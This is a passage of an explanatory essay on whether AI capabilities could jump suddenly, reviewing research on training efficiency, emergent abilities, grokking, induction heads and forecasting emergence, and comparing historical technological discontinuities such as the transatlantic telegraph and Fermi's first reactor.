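Most of the gain came from better answer formatting. The grading program looks for the final answer in a box, and the untrained model used a box in only 60% of its answers to MATH500. When the researchers rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, the score rose by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem added another 7.4 points. Twenty steps of training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward, raised the model's score from 36.0% to 63.4%. By contrast, the version that Qwen's developers had already tuned went from 73.4% to 74.6%,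 and a model from the Llama family went from 40.8% to 45.8%.

The 7.4-point gain is harder to explain away, and training on one geometry problem also improved the small Qwen model's results outside mathematics, from 48.0% to 55.8% on a set of easy science questions and from 30.2% to 33.4% on a harder set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen maths problem can improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better still. These gains in other subjects are more worrying for overseers than the headline figure, because someone who changes the maths training may see no reason to repeat the chemistry tests.

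Reported gains in small models also need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same small DeepSeek model. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15% on maths tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models did better on the 2024 competition than on the 2025 one, which suggests that their training had fitted the older test too closely. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better than the original model on all the tests.

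### What the transformer and Chinchilla changed

Before 2017, the standard architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, which it updates after each word. If a name appears on the first page and matters again on the third, the summary has to retain it through hundreds of updates.

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every earlier word. When it processes a new word, it weights each earlier word by relevance and takes the weighted average of their lists. In an invented example, when it reaches "she" in a long report, it gives a weight of 0.8 to the name of an engineer three pages back and shares the remaining 0.2 among all the other earlier words. It can use the name in one step, however long the text is. During training, the transformer can also process all the words of a text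 at once, because no word has to wait for a summary of the words before it. This suits graphics chips very well and saves time, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so it doesn't count towards the 77-fold gain in the table.

Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, required no new component, only a different balance between model size and the amount of training text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A developer with a hundred times more computing power could therefore train a model a hundred times larger on the same text, train a model ten times larger on ten times more text, or choose something in between. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase to make the model larger. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built Chinchilla, found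 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the first study. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only beyond it. For two years, any large developer could have made this improvement by changing a ratio, but the published advice recommended the opposite. The gain was a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023, and less than ten across much of the range that developers use. These estimates assume that developers followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

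### Where a decade of efficiency came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, not counting growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes produced that improvement. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of these replacements less than doubled the computing power needed.

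The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate improvements should have made the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. A jump built from ten small changes, each improving efficiency by a factor of 1.5, should therefore be rather less than 1.5¹⁰, or 58.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 at a high level of error and 29 at a lower level, which only larger training runs reach. Extending the same curve to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. For 2023 budgets, the researchers estimated that the gain from LSTMs to early transformers was a factor of 352. The components that developers had added to transformers since 2017 did not become more valuable with scale.

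The reconstruction for 2023 multiplies gains of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from Chinchilla and 2.6 from everything else, giving about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of this total. The original estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. Better training data or many minor changes might explain some of the difference, or the original estimate may be too high.

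This is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 30 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the curve would change the multipliers considerably. Better settings might also have helped the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and harnesses, which account for half of the cases in the table. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

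Still, most of the improvement came from two changes, with long stretches of minor refinement around them. Progress in other fields looks smoother in older evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, in which improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over years. Grace warned that the data were noisy and probably favoured areas that were progressing quickly.

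### Do gains in small models carry over to large ones?

In a guest essay for the research group Epoch AI, Josephson separates improvements that help at any scale from those that show little benefit without a lot of computing power, which small trials could miss. His team added three improvements of the first kind to a model with 165 million parameters and measured a combined 3.5-fold gain. He puts the transformer in the second kind, with a 10- to 50-fold gain or more at large scale. He estimates that the second kind accounts for perhaps 99% of the historical total gain.

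A more modest example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, which already had enough memory, and saw little benefit. It became important once models grew larger.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, objects that developers can run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate from the results. He also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer projects now train at the largest scale. Josephson accepts that this is a fair point, but thinks it overlooks how much larger "small" experiments have become. A trial at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to show which ideas will become more valuable at larger scale. Josephson's own evidence is also limited because he tested only one model size and relied on the literature to classify most of the changes.

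*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the issue in two formulas. Let C be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used in training. The conventional model is

C = A × T,

so better algorithms always help. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Take T as 100 and A as 50, which gives a C of 5,000. Doubling A gives 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100. In such a world, a brilliant new algorithm would sit idle until somebody built more data centres.

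The same paper offers another, less reassuring explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different ones. If so, the record since 2012 is a poor guide to what a large number of AI researchers could find without new hardware.

Scale dependence could make an unnoticed jump less likely in one way and more likely in another. The largest gains have gone to developers with large clusters, whose work other people watch. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that a transformative method may look modest in a small trial, and that some methods might even make a small model worse. A developer could then test a change responsibly, see almost no improvement, include it in a large run for some minor reason, and be surprised by the result. Critics of the Sable story assume that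 the company would have seen the jump coming in small trials, but with this kind of change it might not have.

### Why a leap on one test can be a small step overall

DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 77.9% on competition maths, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. The two were almost level on general knowledge, at 88.8% and 88.5%, and R1-Zero scored 43.2% against 42.0% on a test of repairing real software. R1-Zero was much worse at following formatting instructions, and it scored only 12.2% on a test of editing code, against 49.6% for the chat model.

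DeepSeek published results for both models on 20 measures that run from 0 to 100. The unweighted average was 67.4 for the chat model and 67.3 for R1-Zero, so R1-Zero was no better on average even though it had nearly doubled the maths score. DeepSeek then put the base model through several more stages of training to make R1, which made up for R1-Zero's losses on other measures and averaged 78.8. The reasoning gain did become part of a broader improvement, but that took more work, and the average rose by 11 points, compared with 40 for the maths score.

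A second reason is the shape of test scores. Weak models fail almost every question on a hard test and strong ones pass almost every question, so the score climbs steeply only in between. Suppose ability is a number on a scale that rises by 15 points a year, and that a test is pitched at 150, with a score of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (ability − 150))).

A model with an ability of 145 scores 18%, and one with 155 scores 82%. The newspapers would report a breakthrough, yet the ten points between them are eight months of ordinary progress. (The test is invented.)

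Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year.

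Over part of the same period, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, on the standard harness. By comparison, the index rises about seven points in half a year at its usual rate.

A small change may have contributed to the acceleration of 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, and in DeepSeek's comparison, o1 scored 79.2% on the AIME 2024 math exam, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May of that year, scored 9.3%. If reinforcement learning on checkable answers caused the acceleration, an idea that fits in one formula nearly doubled the speed of progress. But spending on chips, data and staff was also growing, and their effects cannot be separated using the index. Whatever the cause, progress sped up and then continued at the new rate for two years, which does not look like a sudden jump.

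The index could miss a sudden jump in capability because it doesn't measure abilities that nobody tests and includes a model only once outsiders can obtain scores for it.

### Did the transformer bend the trend or break it?

The transformer is probably the best historical test of how much one new design can improve language models, and sceptics of sudden jumps cite it as evidence. Compared with the trend in the best LSTMs' prediction errors up to 2016, the rate of improvement afterwards changed by less than a factor of two. For a single innovation in the 2030s to bring as much progress in one year as the previous eight years together, the rate would have to rise about eightfold, far more than it did after the transformer.

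Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues help explain why the bend was so gentle. The researchers estimate that computing budgets for notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. A modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by a further 63% a year, because its advantage increases with scale. Combined, the two give growth by a factor of 6.7 a year instead of 4.1, which makes the line only about 35% steeper on a logarithmic scale. Relative to another transformer, the same models show no gain in efficiency from year to year.

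A jump would also have occurred if everyone had switched to the new architecture overnight. A 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth in computing power at 4.1 times a year. That would be a discontinuity, though well short of the ten years that AI Impacts treats as rare. Three years is probably an overestimate, because it ignores the other improvements that would have arrived in that time. In practice, developers adopted the architecture gradually, which spread out the effect.

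But the argument concerns prediction error, and a small drop in error can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow or train for longer, even while the error falls smoothly. The curve also records only the best result at each date. If people switch to a new design early, as Christiano expects, the curve looks smooth even if the new design has almost nothing in common with the old one.

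The transformer is also a single case, from a time when no language model could contribute to AI research.

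## Do abilities appear suddenly during training?

Some abilities do appear suddenly. In small language models, researchers have seen an ability emerge within 1% of a training run while the average prediction error barely changed. Strict scoring explains part of the suddenness in the best-known examples, and in some cases the underlying process is gradual. But researchers have mostly found that process by studying a finished model, and the few successful forecasts were of abilities that someone already knew to look for.

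### What a developer sees

During a training run, the staff mainly watch the loss, a measure of prediction error. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The training program plots the average loss over many tokens, which normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly.

The program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment. Staff can load a checkpoint and test it like a finished model. Pythia, a family of openly published models, has 154 checkpoints per 143,000-step run, most of them 1,000 steps apart. If a run with that many steps took three months, 1,000 steps would take about 15 hours.

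A new ability can easily go unnoticed on the loss curve. As an invented example, suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 because it has learned to add. The average loss falls by about 0.00005, too little to see on the plot. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) make the same point about real models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, writing that the appearance of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

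### The claim of emergent abilities

The debate about sudden abilities began with comparisons between finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

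Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on another test, Word in Context, when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without any significant change of architecture, so the problem turned out to be a lack of scale.

Wei and colleagues also found techniques that work only on large models. Asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but improved that of a model with about 100 billion. Like multi-query attention, both techniques would have given disappointing results in small trials.

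### How strict scoring makes progress look sudden

The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models had been improving steadily and that the tests gave no credit for it. If a task needs n correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability

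success = pⁿ.

This treats the steps as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't quite true. For a task with 20 steps, it gives:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

The chance of getting one step right, p, is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all 20 steps right is e^(−20 × loss). Each time the loss per step halves, the success rate on the whole task rises to its square root. A model that starts at 0.03% therefore goes to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a 0.03% success rate would almost certainly score zero, and one with a 1.8% success rate might too.

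Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how the ability is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden rise became a smooth improvement. When they still required the whole answer to be right but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The jumps also looked sharper because there were few model sizes to compare. OpenAI offered the GPT-3 family in four sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next.

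This explains the shape of the curve, but a person who needs all 20 steps gets little from a system that usually fails at one of them. At 80% success per step, the system fails the whole task 99 times in 100, and nobody would rely on it. At 99%, it can do most of the work alone. Overseers can track the gradual improvement in between, but the practical consequences still appear over a short part of it.

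The same arithmetic shows how a small change could cause a jump. Suppose a new harness lets the system recognise a failed step and retry it once. Accuracy per step rises from 80% to 96%, and success on the 20-step task rises from 1% to 44%, without any change to the model. Real gains would be smaller, because this calculation assumes that the system always recognises its mistakes and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

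Partial credit also requires knowing what the steps are. That is easy for sums, where every digit has a right answer. The steps of a research project lasting several weeks have no set right answers, and even afterwards its staff may disagree about which ones were mistakes.

### Is anything left after the scoring is fixed?

Jumps on multiple-choice questions are harder to attribute to scoring, because the model gives only one answer. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of these questions with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where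 lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as high, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes that paper's conclusion that abilities appear when the training loss reaches "a certain tipping point", regardless of how the abilities are scored. If so, a small change that lowers the loss only slightly could push a model past that point. Developers could watch for known thresholds, but they can't locate a threshold until some model has crossed it. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

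### Grokking: a long wait, then a jump

The most dramatic sudden jump within a single training run is grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained the model on half of all possible problems and tested it on the rest.

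A model trained on half of a set of problems answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little progress before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the model could only memorise. On a related task, removing one percentage point of the training data increased the median time needed to solve unseen problems by 40 to 50%.

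Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait before grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and then analyzed the trained network. It had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and read off the result. It did this at five frequencies, wrapping the numbers around the circle at a different rate for each.

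The researchers could then measure how much the network relied on these frequencies at earlier checkpoints. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. The circular method then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, although the test loss stayed flat. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, removed the memorised answers. The test results suddenly improved only at this stage, so the new method had existed for thousands of passes before any test of behaviour could detect it.

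But the measurement required the finished network, because nobody knew beforehand which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that researchers still typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

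Grokking also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks like these. Power and colleagues found that with more data, results on the training and test problems improve together. Long delays are therefore less likely when a language model trains on a huge amount of varied text than when it trains on a small set of problems.

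### Induction heads: a jump in ordinary training

Large language models go through at least one abrupt change early in training. It involves induction heads, a type of attention head, which is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. Induction heads help the model continue repeated patterns. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a story, the model should expect "leys" after the next "Durs". This takes two heads in different layers. The first labels each token with the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose label matches the current token, and copies that earlier token.

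Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for a large model is 1 or 2% of the run. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the window, the loss at the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. This means that the probability a model gave the correct token was typically less than 16% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th before the window, and about 50% higher after it.

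This change was large enough to make the only visible bump in the loss curve during the whole run. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, the models had more trouble predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

A very small design change could move the jump. The researchers gave each attention head one extra adjustable number, which let it blend information about a token with information about the token before. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads also removed much of the ability to learn from earlier text. In large models, the evidence that induction heads produce this ability is mostly that it improved at about the same time as they formed, and that timing is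 sometimes based on only 15 checkpoints.

### The same recipe, different abilities

A model starts training with random parameters, usually on shuffled data. A number called the seed determines both the parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes on addition, changing only the seed. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to handle the 40-digit problems and those that had not, with few in between.

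As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model at each size can't see this. If her two smaller models fail and the largest succeeds, she may conclude that the ability requires the largest size. The split between successful and failed models remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring can't fully explain it.

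They found a similar split in a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They wiped its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it with 80 different random seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The training loss showed no such split. The models differed largely in whether they had learned to give answers in the required format, a less impressive ability than knowing the answers.

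*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) tracked how abilities emerged during training in Pythia models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but at unpredictable points in training. The probability of the right answer stayed very small for a long time, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

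To find out what had changed, the researchers recorded which earlier words each attention head used just after the leap. They then imposed the patterns of 16 heads on the checkpoint from just before the leap, and this alone recovered most of the missing performance. This is a small-scale version of the missing component that Yudkowsky imagines, since the rest of what the model needed was already in place. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, nudging the heads towards the right pattern made a model learn smoothly and almost at once. The researchers could do this only because they had designed the task and knew the pattern.

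Random variation makes small trials less informative. If a model of a given size has a 30% chance of acquiring an ability, three trial runs will all fail to produce it about a third of the time. Training many copies is too expensive at the largest scale, so nobody knows how much the outcome of a leading company's run depends on luck. Larger models did learn these tasks more reliably, but luck probably matters most for abilities that a model can only barely learn, and those are the ones overseers would most like to know about.

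### What can developers forecast?

Developers can forecast the average loss quite well. According to Wei and colleagues, loss curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. Predicting particular abilities from the loss is harder.

Developers who already have a test for an ability can use small models to help forecast whether a larger one will acquire it. They can give partial credit and use enough questions to measure very low success rates. They can also give a small model extra training on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which some abilities appeared in smaller models after such training, which suggests that these models had the capacity but had seen too few examples. A forecast should include both the chance that a large model acquires the ability and how well it performs if it does.

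Predicting when an ability will appear within a run is newer. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, and watched for the head that attends to the previous token, which an induction head needs. This head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. Howe used the first 15 runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within the window in all of the other 15. The rule then passed two tests on new set-ups with its numbers fixed in advance, forecasting 10 out of 10 cases correctly in one and 9 out of 10 in the other. The best rule based on the training loss gave only 50 steps' warning.

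Howe also looked for cases where the method fails. In an artificial language where noting the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs set up so that induction could not develop. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) changed how long the warning was, but the alarm still came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. If this held in a large run, the alarm for an ability that appears on day 60 would come around day 50. So far the evidence comes from one researcher's preprint on small models, and from published checkpoints of three model families in which the early head also formed first.

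All these forecasts require someone to name the ability first, and Howe's also requires a known precursor. Researchers had that knowledge for induction heads because they had already studied the inner workings of other models. The long-project skill at the invented company had no test and no known precursor, so none of these methods would have predicted it.

Changing how a model is trained can also make a monitor less useful as a warning. In Howe's experiments on grokking, the monitor that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training method, the warning time dropped sharply because the signals used to hold back false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler probe still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms.

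## What do past technological jumps show?

Several technologies have made large jumps, but nearly all the well-documented jumps came from big, conspicuous projects. AI Impacts found ten that each brought more than a century of progress at once, and only one of them seems to have come from a small change. A nuclear reactor and two stock-market accidents are more useful comparisons for the rest of the scenario. In all three, a process could run faster than people could follow, and the outcome depended largely on what people had prepared beforehand.

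### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by asking how long the old trend would have needed to reach the new record. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the researchers calculate

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record.

Before 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic only by ship. The fastest crossings had improved from about 11.0 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 0.21 knots a year. In August 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable could carry a 140-character message at an average speed of about 455 knots. At 0.21 knots a year, ships would have needed nearly 2,090 years to gain the extra 441 knots. Subtracting the two years between 1856 and 1858 gives the 2,085-year jump reported in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

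This figure depends on treating the old trend as a straight line. If ships were getting faster by a constant percentage, about 1.7% a year, the cable was only about 200 years early. The cable was also faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words, since it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words from Queen Victoria. It failed after six weeks. AI Impacts had expected jumps to be more likely on such a narrow measure, because the measure excludes methods that work only on land, such as chains of semaphore towers.

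### The ten largest jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 trends (38 in her summary). Ten events clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate, and another 53 caused jumps that were smaller or less certain. The table lists the ten events, with the size of each jump taken from AI Impacts' data.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | What it took |
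|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 | A colossal stone building |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | A ship about five times as heavy as any before |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | An ocean cable, among several failed attempts |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A heavier cable, laid by the *Great Eastern* |
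| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 | The largest gun of the First World War |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | A modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span, from 1,850 to 3,501 feet | 132 | A huge bridge with a new, thinner design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | A project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars |
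| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A new kind of long-range rocket |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction, from 35 to 93 kelvin | 140 | A new recipe in a family of ceramics |

The jump in superconductors is the only one here that clearly came from a small change. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and since 1911 physicists had been finding materials that worked at higher temperatures. Their theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related compound almost tripled the record. As with Bostrom's elusive insight, the last step was easy to copy but came after decades of searching. Researchers noticed the jump because they were trying to raise the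 temperature at which superconductors work.

Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight is a borderline case. They used an existing aircraft, and the jump came from crossing a threshold of distance. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range to cross the Atlantic in 1903, its speed of 30 miles per hour would have put it only about six years of progress ahead of ships. Aeroplanes got faster over the next 16 years, but this didn't shorten the crossing until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. That aeroplane crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

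The missile also had to reach a high speed before it could cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone could have forecast the jump from rocket speeds, but not from a chart of the fastest Atlantic crossings. The equivalent for AI would be to track the abilities a system needs for long projects while it still fails at those projects.

### How common are such jumps?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in past trends. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty and some by searching for images of abrupt graphs, and studied cases for which they could find data. Because this search favored trends that had jumped, the investigation treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

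The record is also a poor guide to unnoticed jumps, because people can only suggest jumps they have heard of. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to represent more than a thousand years of progress, far more than Eli Whitney's gin of 1793. They might be forgotten leaps, but AI Impacts suspects that the apparent jumps come from gaps in its data.

Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. The average rate was one per thousand years per trend, which would give any one measure of AI about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade. But some of the trends span millennia with hardly any data. Measured per data point instead, the rate was 1.4%. At that rate, a field that set a new record every month would have about a 16% chance of a large, clear jump within a year. It is unclear from the history which calculation suits AI. If only one large jump in ten comes from a small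 change, the chance of a jump from a small change is about a tenth of each figure.

These figures also concern jumps of at least a century's progress, while the scenario might need only a few years of AI progress to arrive at once. AI Impacts studied two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. The best chess program was at most about four years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead, but the trend before it covered only two years.

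Nuño Sempere looked for a base rate that does not depend on nominated cases. His first study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, responded to AI Impacts' call for research on suspected jumps. For *A Prior for Technological Discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia category on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity and that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. This rate is hard to compare with AI Impacts' similar figure of 32%, because Sempere mostly judged whole technologies by reading about them, while AI Impacts calculated jumps on particular measures. Neither percentage is a yearly probability.

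The choice of measure or trend line can create or remove a jump. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps, including uncertain ones, in trends in product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in all other trends. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in power per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier warships better.

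Some historical evidence suggests that progress stays fast after a jump. Growth changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are counterexamples. Nobody built a structure taller than the tallest pyramid for almost four thousand years, and it took about forty years for a ship to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures.

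### Why Fermi's team was not surprised

The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, crossed a sharp threshold under close observation. Neutrons carry the reaction from one uranium atom to the next. If each fission causes k more fissions on average, a burst of N neutrons becomes N × kⁿ after n rounds, so the burst dies out when k is below 1.

Some uranium atoms also split spontaneously, adding a steady S neutrons per round. While k is below 1, the total levels off at S/(1 − k), by the same sum as for an AI's self-improvement. At k = 1 the total no longer levels off, and above 1 it grows exponentially until something changes k.

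Builders can also use the formula to see the threshold coming. The trickle divided by the total equals 1 − k, which falls to zero at the threshold. In an invented example, this ratio is 0.30 when a pile has 40 layers and 0.15 when it has 50. A straight line through the two ratios reaches zero at layer 60, even though the neutron count has only doubled, which may not look alarming.

Fermi's team used a version of this line that allowed for the pile's changing size. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes how the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre every night and measured in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They compared the result with readings from a neutron counter inside the pile. They also kept neutron-absorbing cadmium strips in the pile, and as it grew they removed the strips once a day to check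 how close it was to the threshold.

Theory alone would not have been accurate enough, because earlier experiments had led the team to underestimate k. The pile reached the threshold at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The builders learned this from daily measurements during construction, so they added only one more layer.

On 2 December 1942, the team withdrew the last control rod in steps. At an early step, Fermi correctly predicted where the neutron reading would level off. At 11:30 an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile and shut it down, although the reaction was still below the threshold. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the final pull and announced that this time the reading would keep climbing.

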